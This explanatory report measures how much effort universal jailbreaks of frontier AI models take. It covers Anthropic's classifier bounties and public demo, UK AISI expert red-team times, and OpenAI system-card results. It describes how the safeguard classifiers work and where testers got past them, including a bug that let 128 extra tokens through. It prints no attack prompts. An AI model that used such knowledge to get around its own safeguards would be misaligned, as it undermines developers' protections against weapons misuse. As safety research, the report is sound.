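# What it costs to find a universal jailbreak in a frontier AI model: the measurements

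## What counts as a universal jailbreak, and how its cost is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce an answer its developer meant it to withhold. Developers train large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with things like chemical weapons, but users keep finding ways around the training. With most jailbreaks, a wording that works on one question fails on the next, and the attacker has to start again. A universal jailbreak is one reusable prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that the strategy must work reliably and the answers must be specific, so anyone who has such a strategy effectively has a model without safeguards.

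In this report, "safeguards" means everything a developer deploys to stop misuse, including the model's training, monitoring and account bans. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects its safeguards to stop every attack, so it is more useful to ask how much work a successful attack takes. Since 2024, companies have paid outside red-teamers (people who attack a system with permission to test it) to look for universal jailbreaks. Government institutes have run their own searches, and researchers have automated parts of the work. Their figures range from minutes to thousands of hours, partly because the models differ and partly because the testers counted different things.

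Universal jailbreaks are a concern because a single answer is of limited use to a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that such a person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and OpenAI's threat model for biology uses the same timescale. A non-expert also cannot check the answers, and would act on a wrong figure that an expert might notice.

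Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with rough numbers from a toy model, in which a project has 50 steps that must all succeed. A novice completes each step 95% of the time with answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, and 50% of the time with answers half as detailed. With the unguarded model, the novice finishes the project about 8% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times). If safeguards leave 60% of the answers fully detailed and cut the rest to half, the chance per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million. The exact figure deserves little weight, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because real steps depend on one another and a novice who fails can ask again, but small losses of reliability compound over a long project.

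The argument depends on the project being long. Anthropic concedes that a novice might instead get a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, in which case a narrow jailbreak could be enough. The company considers this less likely, so the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

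### Refusal training and classifiers

On a well-protected system, an attacker has to get past both the model's refusal training and a set of classifiers. Refusal training was the baseline protection on Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4. The classifiers are separate models or detectors that read prompts and answers and block those they score as harmful. A strategy that gets the model to answer still fails if a classifier blocks the question or the answer.

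In the system that Sharma and colleagues tested, one classifier reads the prompt before the model replies. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can cut an answer off in mid-sentence. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless in isolation. In the final version of that system, a detector that needs very little compute first reads the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier.

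*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the work, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-made jailbreak prompts, and that the same model behind classifiers blocked over 95%. These rates come from a fixed list of prompts, so they don't measure resistance to a person who adapts to each refusal. The bounties and red-team exercises exist to test that.

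Anthropic deployed classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) presents that model as the first release under the company's stricter standard. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other software. In that system, a fast classifier checks only whether a passage concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines its category of biological risk and whether the user may see it. The checks cover the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

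OpenAI also bans accounts. When it sent two days of red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement process, reviewers banned everyone who had been active. A real attacker has to deal with both bans and patches. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout a week-long public demo in February 2025, but in normal operation it could have investigated persistent users and patched the holes they found. Hours from such a test measure the work of beating the model and its classifiers, but not the additional work of staying undetected.

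### Scoring the answers

Testing a jailbreak requires deciding whether the answers it produces are detailed enough to matter. Sharma and colleagues set the pattern for later tests. They put each target question to a version of the model without safeguards several times. A language model then listed the details that recurred in those answers, and each detail became one point on a rubric. To grade an attack, another model counts how many of the points appear in the answer the attacker obtained and compares the total with the unguarded model's average. The question counts as answered if the total is at least half that average.

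Setting the pass mark at half the unguarded model's average score is a convention, and testers have not always followed it. In Anthropic's February 2025 demo, the pass mark ranged from 42% of that average on one question to 91% on another, according to the scores Anthropic published.

The remaining choice is the success bar, or how many questions an attack must get answered. The scores below are invented, and the pass mark is half the unguarded average.

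| Question | Unguarded average | Pass mark | Attack's score | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 7 | 14 | 7 | 5 | no |
| 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | no |

The attack passes six questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes more than five of eight, so this one qualifies. A programme that required all eight would report that it had found no universal jailbreak. If the pass mark for detail were raised to three-quarters of the unguarded average, the level at which Anthropic's later bounties paid a bonus, the attack would pass only questions 1, 2 and 4.

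The thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal vary widely. Sharma and colleagues required it to get answers to all ten of their questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research group FAR.AI, required 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, or 75%. OpenAI asks its bounty participants to climb a "ladder" of steps with a single strategy. Requiring a single strategy matters because a person can also use a different trick for each question. In Anthropic's demo, four participants got all eight questions answered, but the company judged only one of the four methods to be clearly universal.

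Sharma and colleagues found that the top-scoring reports under their bounty's rubric often consisted of long answers that earned points without being much use. The testers also told participants which answers had passed, whereas an attacker without a grader could find out whether an answer was right only by following it. Both the scoring and the feedback make a jailbreak look easier to find than it would be in practice. But a criminal group might have more time, skill or motivation than people competing for a prize, and no grading scheme can correct for that.

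### Hours, queries, dollars and prizes

Pooled hours are the total time spent by all participants, including those who found nothing. Participants don't record their hours, so testers estimate the total from usage logs. Sharma and colleagues divided the logs into short intervals of equal length and added up the intervals in which each participant sent at least one query. They chose the length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. For their bounty this gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is the conservative end of that range. If participants overstated their hours in the survey, the estimate is too high. Pooled hours also give a beginner's time the same weight as a specialist's.

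Finder's hours are the hours spent by the person who succeeded, usually as reported by that person. They understate the effort needed to find a jailbreak because they leave out everyone who failed. The four people who cleared Anthropic's demo spent an average of 50 hours each, or about 200 in total. All participants together spent about 3,700 hours, so about 3,500 went to attempts that never got through all eight questions. The 50-hour figure would suit someone who could pick a successful finder in advance. An attacker starting from scratch doesn't know whether he will succeed or stall, as several hundred participants did, so the pooled figure of about 925 hours per success is a better guide for him.

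Finder's hours are also a flawed measure because they cannot exceed the time people are willing or able to spend. For example, if a discovery takes 4,000 hours of search on average, with the same chance of success in every hour, and each participant gives up after 60 hours, the few who succeed will report about 30 hours on average. If the system were ten times harder to jailbreak, fewer people would succeed, but they would still report about 30 hours.

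Queries are easier to count. Cunningham and colleagues report vulnerabilities per thousand queries to compare systems that received unequal amounts of attention. They include only users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who might have been using the programme for something other than red-teaming. A query count is a weak measure of effort because a person may need several minutes to think up one query, while a script can send hundreds in that time, so a hundred thousand queries might take months of labour or a night of computing.

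API cost in dollars is what an attacker pays for the model's answers through the API, the paid channel that programs use to send queries. This measure suits automated searches, where people do little once the program is running, but it leaves out the labour of writing the program. Timm and colleagues state that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their tooling.

Prize money is what a developer offers for a jailbreak, rather than a measure of the work needed to find one. Anthropic estimated that its top bounty of $26,000 came to $520 an hour, assuming a good universal jailbreak takes 50 hours. That estimate counts only the finder's hours. At the demo's 925 pooled hours per success, the same prize comes to $28 an hour.

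### What one discovery, or none, can establish

Several of the searches for universal jailbreaks found only one or none. Simple statistics can still be used to estimate how many hours of searching it takes to find one, if we assume that every hour has the same small chance of success, regardless of who is searching and how long they have already searched.

A search of H hours that finds nothing gives a 95% lower bound of H/3 on the mean hours per discovery. For example, 3,000 hours without a discovery give a lower bound of 1,000 hours. If the true mean is M hours, the chance of finding nothing in H hours is e^(−H/M), which is about 5% when M is H/3 and smaller when M is lower. The search sets no upper limit on the mean, since there may be nothing to find. Statisticians call this lower bound the rule of three, and Timm and colleagues apply it with candidate attacks in place of hours.

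One discovery in H hours gives a very wide 95% interval for M, from about H/5.6 to about H/0.025, which is forty times the hours spent. The lower limit is the value of M at which a search of that length would make one discovery or none only 2.5% of the time, found by solving e^(−H/M) × (1 + H/M) = 0.025. The upper limit is the value at which the search would make at least one discovery only 2.5% of the time, found by solving 1 − e^(−H/M) = 0.025.

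Suppose that 1,500 pooled hours produced the invented attack in the table and nothing better. At the bar of more than five in eight, the programme has one discovery, and the mean cost lies somewhere between about 270 and 60,000 hours. At eight in eight it has none, and the cost is probably at least 500 hours. (The two lower limits are not quite alike, because the interval leaves 2.5% below it and the rule of three leaves 5%. On the rule of three's footing, the 270 becomes about 320.)

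The assumption of a constant rate is false because people learn. In Anthropic's demo, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. With a constant rate and an even spread of effort, the chance that all four successes would fall in the last two days of seven is (2/7)^4, less than 1%. Effort may not have been even, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but some of the pattern must come from participants learning how to attack the system. If so, an early hour is less likely to produce a jailbreak than a late one, and 3,000 hours from 300 people who try for ten hours each are weak evidence about a team that keeps going for a thousand hours.

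The assumption also fails when attackers differ in skill. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The lower bound from a search that finds nothing therefore applies to attackers like the participants, with the tools they had. It can also go out of date. Anthropic pointed out in May 2025 that classifier-guarded models were not yet the norm, and that jailbreakers would probably develop methods for them as they became more common.

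## The UK AI Security Institute's expert hours: from ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for risks to national security and the public. Its red team, led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, looks for universal jailbreaks in models from most of the leading companies. AISI has no regulatory power. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it tells them what it finds so that they can fix it. AISI records how long its own specialists need to find a jailbreak, rather than the total hours of hundreds of outside participants, as a bounty does.

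### The position in May 2024

AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It tested the safeguards of four publicly used language models, which it identified only by colours. The testers put harmful questions to each model, first without an attack and then with one. The questions came from a public benchmark and from AISI itself. AISI described the attacks as relatively basic. The testers used one attack per model, tuning it on a small set of questions and then trying it on questions they had held back.

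Without an attack, most of the models refused most of the questions, although one complied with 28% of AISI's own set. Under attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) gives the range as 90% to 100%.

That range depends on the five attempts. If a model complies with an attack 37% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in five is 1 − 0.63^5, or 90%. A model can therefore score 90% while refusing most individual attempts. This made little difference to an attacker, who could resend a prompt in seconds. AISI also asked the models harmless questions on related subjects with the attack in place, and their accuracy did not fall much, so their answers to the harmful questions were probably about as accurate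 as the models could make them.

An attack that works on nearly every question is close to a universal jailbreak, although AISI graded these answers for compliance and not for detail. It did not report how long the attacks took. In a talk the following February, *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) called 2024 "very attacker dominant" and predicted much stronger defences and more sophisticated attackers for 2025. As a sign of progress, he cited early results from a classifier system that Anthropic had not yet deployed.

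### Two models released six months apart

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the expert time its red team needed to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes and the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

AISI counts an attack as a success if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. By that standard, the two attacks performed about equally well. AISI does not name the models. It also withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot compare its standard with the ten questions out of ten that Sharma and colleagues required. The testers worked through the API, sometimes before a model's release and sometimes with safeguards that differed from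 the public version's. AISI adds that a high compliance rate may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

AISI's experts are unusually well prepared. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies said his team had been attacking models for two years and spends much of its time looking for new methods. For *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times reporter watched four of the experts work on a chatbot. When it refused their requests, they used their own program to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. The hours counted for one model don't include the time it took to build such tools and learn to use them. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

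At the top rate for AISI staff below senior leadership, the seven hours spent on the jailbreak would cost roughly £600 in wages. The New York Times reports that these staff earn up to £145,000 a year, which is £88 an hour if they work about 1,650 hours a year. A criminal group could not expect to hire them at that rate, because many of them turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work at AISI.

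The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the first model, the expert found and used an attack that was already public. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone had spent discovering it. On the second, the team had to develop a new universal jailbreak. Part of the 40-fold rise is therefore the difference between using an existing attack and inventing one. A real attacker still needs more time than before, as long as the developer keeps blocking the attacks that become public. Once someone publishes a new one that works, the time everyone else needs drops back to minutes until the developer responds.

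With only one search on each model, luck could also account for some of the gap. If each search had a constant chance of success per minute, and the second model was k times as hard to break as the first, the chance that the second search would take at least 42 times as long (7 hours against 10 minutes) is k/(k + 42). That is about 2% if the models were equally hard and about 11% if the second was five times as hard. A model 400 times as hard would produce a ratio of 42 or less about 10% of the time. So on this assumption the second model was very probably harder, but the figure of 40 could be far off in either direction. The 10 minutes probably depended less on luck than the formula assumes, because the expert already knew an attack that would work.

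### Differences between requests, companies and access

A 40-fold rise is far from typical of AI models. AISI and Davies also compared models available at about the same time, and some of the gaps between them are nearly as large. In the table, an open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The ratio for open-weight models comes from the published summary of Davies's talk.

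| What differs | Harder to jailbreak | Easier to jailbreak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | over 7 hours | 10 minutes | about 40 |
| Type of request, same model | about 5 hours for biological misuse | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 30 |
| Company, recent models (biological misuse) | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes | about 10 |
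| Access | closed models | open-weight models | about 15 |

Some types of request are harder to jailbreak than others, partly because companies often build a classifier for a single category of misuse, which leaves the others much easier to jailbreak. AISI also suggests that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer innocent uses, so blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Protection is uneven even within a category, and some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Davies thinks this explains why public reports on jailbreaking seem to contradict each other. A company can publish strong results for a new model, and users can post harmful answers from it soon afterwards, because they tested different requests.

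Open-weight models gain little from the defences that made other models slower to jailbreak. An attacker who has the parameters can, with little effort, strip out the refusal training and run the model without any classifier, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. AISI found that open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the less well defended closed ones. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

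Differences between companies also complicate the 40-fold figure. AISI describes its two models only as leading systems and does not say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, some of the rise could come from the gap between companies, which was about tenfold for the same kind of request at the same time. The figure also comes from only one pair of models, although the UK government's press statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, suggests a general trend by describing an increase "between model generations". AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse someone measures.

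### Investment or smarter models

According to Davies, people used to think that models would become hard to jailbreak once they were smart enough to understand what an attacker was doing. If that were right, the effort needed to find a jailbreak would rise with each generation of models, whether or not developers spent money on safeguards. AISI looked for this effect in data from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a standard test of AI capability, with how often the competition's attacks succeeded against that model.

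The relationship was weak, with differences in GPQA score accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models did tend to be slightly more robust, as Davies points out, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference. AISI adds that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its defences have not improved to match.

This evidence is limited because the competition measured how often a set of attacks worked, not how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A model could block most of those attacks, yet an expert might need only ten minutes to find a new one that works.

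The comparison between types of request is more convincing, because capability cannot explain why the same model took 5 hours to jailbreak on biology and 10 minutes on other subjects. The developer had probably put more work into defending biology. Biology may instead be easier to defend, but that would not explain the tenfold gap between companies, where every request concerned biological misuse. The companies' models may also have differed in capability, though the competition data suggest that this would account for little of the gap. AISI attributes the gap mostly to how much effort each company put into building and testing its defences, and to which models each chose to protect with its most advanced defences.

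OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives similar evidence. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on several models without their classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model OpenAI had deployed until then, resisted 6% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 97%. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI describes as its fastest and most cost-efficient model, resisted 74%. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to new robustness training, which Luna also received.

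These percentages exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had its attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. Still, a model built for speed and low cost did far better than the previous flagship, which is hard to explain by capability alone.

### Hacking requests in 2026

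By 2026 OpenAI had extended the two-stage classifier system it introduced for biology to requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for these requests after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious query OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. The New York Times reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, which is almost certainly the same result.

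The six-hour figure applies to the safeguards AISI attacked, which OpenAI then updated several times. AISI could not check the final configuration because of a fault in the version OpenAI provided. The safeguards that reached the public may have been harder to beat, or the same attack may have needed only small changes to keep working.

Davies did not list the "other harmful categories" that took about 10 minutes in 2025. If hacking was among them, six hours would be a large increase, and it would fit the view that finding a jailbreak takes longer once a company decides to defend a domain. But the models may have come from different companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

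Later in 2026, OpenAI gave a less precise figure for GPT-5.6. AISI tested the model over several rounds, with OpenAI improving the safeguards after each one. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round and often developed them "within hours". The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

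AISI had help that no real attacker would get. It could read the reasoning of the model that judges whether an answer is allowed, had the exact wording of the policy, and saw the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. An outsider sees only that an answer has stopped and has to guess why. The same attacks would probably have taken an equally skilled outsider longer, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer.

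OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. On a public benchmark of hacking tasks, the best attack it found succeeded 10% of the time, and OpenAI's fixes cut that to zero. AISI's experts found working universal jailbreaks in every round. A large amount of automated searching is therefore weak evidence that a practised person would need a long time to find a universal jailbreak.

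For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations look for jailbreaks. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past the safeguards without making the model much worse at the task. OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent, so the result does not give a lower bound on the time needed. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws), and the company then added mitigations.

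If the expert time needed to find a jailbreak had kept rising 40-fold every six months, seven hours would have become 280 hours after six months and about 11,000 after a year. AISI's results on hacking requests don't suggest growth on that scale. They don't show how the time changed over the same period for biological misuse, where the companies had been building defences for longer.

### What an expert hour measures

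Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. AISI's times do avoid the bias in finder's hours, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025 and so had no failed searches to leave out. They are the actual times this team took to succeed, rather than lower bounds.

A different team might have needed much more or much less time. AISI's experts had already worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, finding attacks and helping to defend against them. They came to each new model already knowing much about how the previous one had failed. A skilled newcomer would first have to learn this without being banned.

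The team's skill also changes between tests. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks. If the experts became twice as fast between the two tests in the 40-fold comparison, the second model would have taken them 14 hours at their earlier speed, and the increase in difficulty would be about 80-fold. Similarly, GPT-5.5 took six hours, slightly less than the seven hours in the earlier comparison, but it may have been a much better defended model attacked by a team with better tools. Testing the seven-hour model again with the team's current tools would show how much of the difference comes from the attackers, provided the model had not been patched since.

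## Anthropic's first two tests: over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, then one in 3,700

Anthropic has tested its classifiers against much larger groups of people than AISI's red team. It first ran a two-month bounty for selected participants, and then, in February 2025, a week-long demo open to anyone. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 8,400 hours attacking the two systems. They found one universal jailbreak.

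### The two-month bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty as a test of safeguards it had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain such as chemical or biological weapons, and ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, including academics, professional red-teamers and beginners, most of whom had some experience of jailbreaking. Of these, 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

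The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers. Participants received a description of the system and ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid more for reports that got more of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then revise the report once.

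Participants sent in 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues, who published the results in January 2025, excluded 28, mostly as not applicable or off topic. None of the other 85 got all ten questions answered at half detail. At full detail, no report got more than five answered, and the most successful participant got six across all their reports. The full-detail scores may understate what participants could have done, because Anthropic paid out at half detail and they had no financial reason to go further.

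The result of zero also depends on where Anthropic set the bar for success. Nine reports got at least seven of the ten questions answered at half detail, so a bar of seven would have produced nine successes, or about one for every 520 hours. Those reports should count for somewhat less, because many of the highest-scoring answers exploited the rubric. But a few hard questions also made a large difference. Only four reports got an adequate answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Someone might have succeeded with an easier set of ten, so Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

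One report at first seemed to get all ten. Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the classifiers to the model. The system should have stopped as soon as the output classifier flagged an answer, but it could send up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words. Sharma and colleagues did not count this report, because the classifier had correctly identified the answer as harmful.

That is a fair way to judge a classifier, but an attacker doesn't care which part of a system fails. Someone measuring the effort needed to break the whole system could reasonably count the report. The bounty would then have produced one discovery in 4,720 hours, and the 95% interval for the mean time per discovery would run from about 850 to 186,000 hours.

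### How Anthropic estimated the hours

The 4,720 hours come from usage logs, which record when people sent queries but not how long they worked. Sharma and colleagues credited each participant with every interval in which he sent a query, so the total depends heavily on the interval's length. Suppose someone sends queries at 10:02, 10:09 and 10:50. His total is half an hour with 15-minute intervals and an hour with one-hour intervals. The logs can't show which total is closer to the time he worked, because he may have spent the gap preparing his next attempt or taking a break.

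Sharma and colleagues estimated the length of the test from the survey answers of 69 participants. Anthropic paid $50 for each answer and told participants that the payment didn't depend on how many hours they reported.

To check the method, Sharma and colleagues fitted the interval length to 45 of the respondents and used it to predict the total hours of the other 24, repeating this with 1,000 different splits. The usual way of calculating a margin of error gave ranges that were far too narrow. A range had to include about 99.9% of the simulated estimates to contain the right total 90% of the time. For the whole programme, this wider range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

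The interval accounts for chance differences between respondents, but not for the possibility that they all overstated their hours. Automated queries probably had little effect on the estimate, which changed by less than 150 hours when Sharma and colleagues excluded queries that arrived much faster than the fastest manual rate.

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 1,570 pooled hours on the mean time to find one. If the testing took only 3,242 hours, the low estimate, the bound is about 1,080.

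These hours average about 26 for each of the 183 active participants over two months. The people who cleared the later demo spent 50 hours each on average, so many of the bounty's participants may have stopped before they had learned enough to succeed. The bound also probably doesn't apply to a practised team. AISI attacked other prototypes of the system, and by the end of 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

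### Refusals and running costs

The prototype that gave the lower bound of 1,570 hours refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so it would have been useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues had set it to favour security over convenience. The hours spent attacking a system mean little without its refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would be impossible to jailbreak.

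Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers that needed less compute, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. They gave these classifiers a longer list of harmless subjects to allow and had them block only information about chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

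People who asked about chemistry were refused more often. In 1,000 everyday conversations about it, the model refused 3.6% of requests on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, but only 1.5% of those in an easier exam. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes for the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

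The new classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, calculated from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of real conversations (about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens). Both classifiers cost the same per token, so about 97% of the added cost came from checking users' long prompts.

Sharma and colleagues considered these drawbacks small enough for the system to be practical. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's later bounties, wrote that the same drawbacks had limited its use. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the system that replaced it adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic.

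Participants spent the 3,000 hours of red-teaming on the compute-heavy prototype, not on the system that achieved the 0.38% and the 23.7%, though the abstract of the 2025 paper reports all three figures close together. Sharma and colleagues also used the newer method to retrain classifiers on the bounty's subject. This version refused about 1.7% of traffic and resisted a sample of the bounty's queries better than the prototype had. But participants had written those queries to beat the prototype, and nobody had yet spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in the retrained version.

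### Why 86% and 4.4% are not costs

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers that took less compute to run with automated attacks. They generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, and kept only prompts that worked on a model without safeguards. Some came from known methods, and others were new or designed to beat classifiers. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

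The grader was more lenient than the bounty's. An answer could pass if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones. In a separate check of 10,000 answers, the output classifier cut off 117 only after harmful information had appeared.

At these success rates, an attacker who wants one answer would need about 1.2 attempts on average without classifiers and 23 with them, assuming each prompt has an independent chance of working. That is a 20-fold increase, but a script could make 23 attempts in minutes.

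Now suppose the attacker wants a universal jailbreak, and his chances on each of the ten questions are independent. A strategy would get past all ten 22% of the time without classifiers (0.86 to the tenth power), and about three times in a hundred trillion with them, so the classifiers would make the search eight trillion times as long. Both calculations start from the same two percentages, and neither is realistic, because a strategy that beats a classifier on one question is more likely to beat it on the next. No single method in the collection worked on all ten questions, which is a more useful result, although it is little evidence about methods that people might invent later.

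A success rate also depends on who wrote the prompts. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the queries from their bounty and ran them on several versions of the system, with these results:

| Safeguards on the model | Share of bounty queries that got a passing answer |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on prompts | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on prompts and answers | 0.5% |

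Refusal training alone let through 86% of the automated prompts but only 14% of the bounty queries. Refusal training accounts for little of the lower figure, since the model with no safeguards answered only 16% of the same queries well enough to pass. Participants had often changed the questions so much to avoid the classifiers that they were no longer asking for the information they needed.

### A week open to the public

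Anthropic's demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automatic grader judged whether each answer was detailed enough by comparing it with an unguarded model's answer. On the first day, VentureBeat reported an interface bug that let people advance through the levels without a jailbreak. The bug doesn't seem to have affected the final result, as Anthropic counted nobody as passing all eight levels in the first five days.

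Four participants then did so on the sixth and seventh days. One of them, a team of two, had a strategy that Anthropic accepted as universal in its public summary. Anthropic considered another strategy borderline because its finder had to supply parts of the last answer himself and make substantial changes for some other questions. A novice couldn't have used it the same way, since he wouldn't have known any of the answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* (2025) explains that the other two winners passed the levels with several separate jailbreaks.

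The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most people tried again. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

| | Bounty | Public demo |
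|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | one week |
| People counted | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Pooled hours | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | about 3,700 |
| Target questions | ten | eight |
| Feedback on answers | one round per report | automatic, on every submission |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on day three |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
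| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |

One universal jailbreak is too few to show that the second system was weaker than the first. The demo accounted for 44% of the hours across both tests, so if the systems were equally hard to break and participants found one universal jailbreak in total, there was a 44% chance that it would be in the demo. The systems may well have differed, since the demo covered only chemical weapons and Anthropic had reduced refusals since the prototype, but the two tests can't measure how much difference this made.

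### One discovery, or four

One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives a 95% interval for the mean cost of about 660 to 146,000 hours. The range is so wide that it fits both a system that a small team could break in a few months and one that would take a single person most of a lifetime. Counting the borderline case or the other winners as successes narrows it considerably:

| What counts as a success | Number | Hours per success | 95% interval |
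|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 660 to 146,000 |
| Universal or borderline | 2 | 1,850 | 510 to 15,300 |
| All eight answered by any method | 4 | 925 | 360 to 3,400 |

The lower limits are fairly close together, but the upper limits differ more than 40-fold. The demo is therefore better evidence that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least several hundred pooled hours than evidence of any maximum. The last row has the most data but describes an easier task. Someone who used a different trick for each of eight questions may need a new one for the ninth, and a weapons project would involve dozens of questions.

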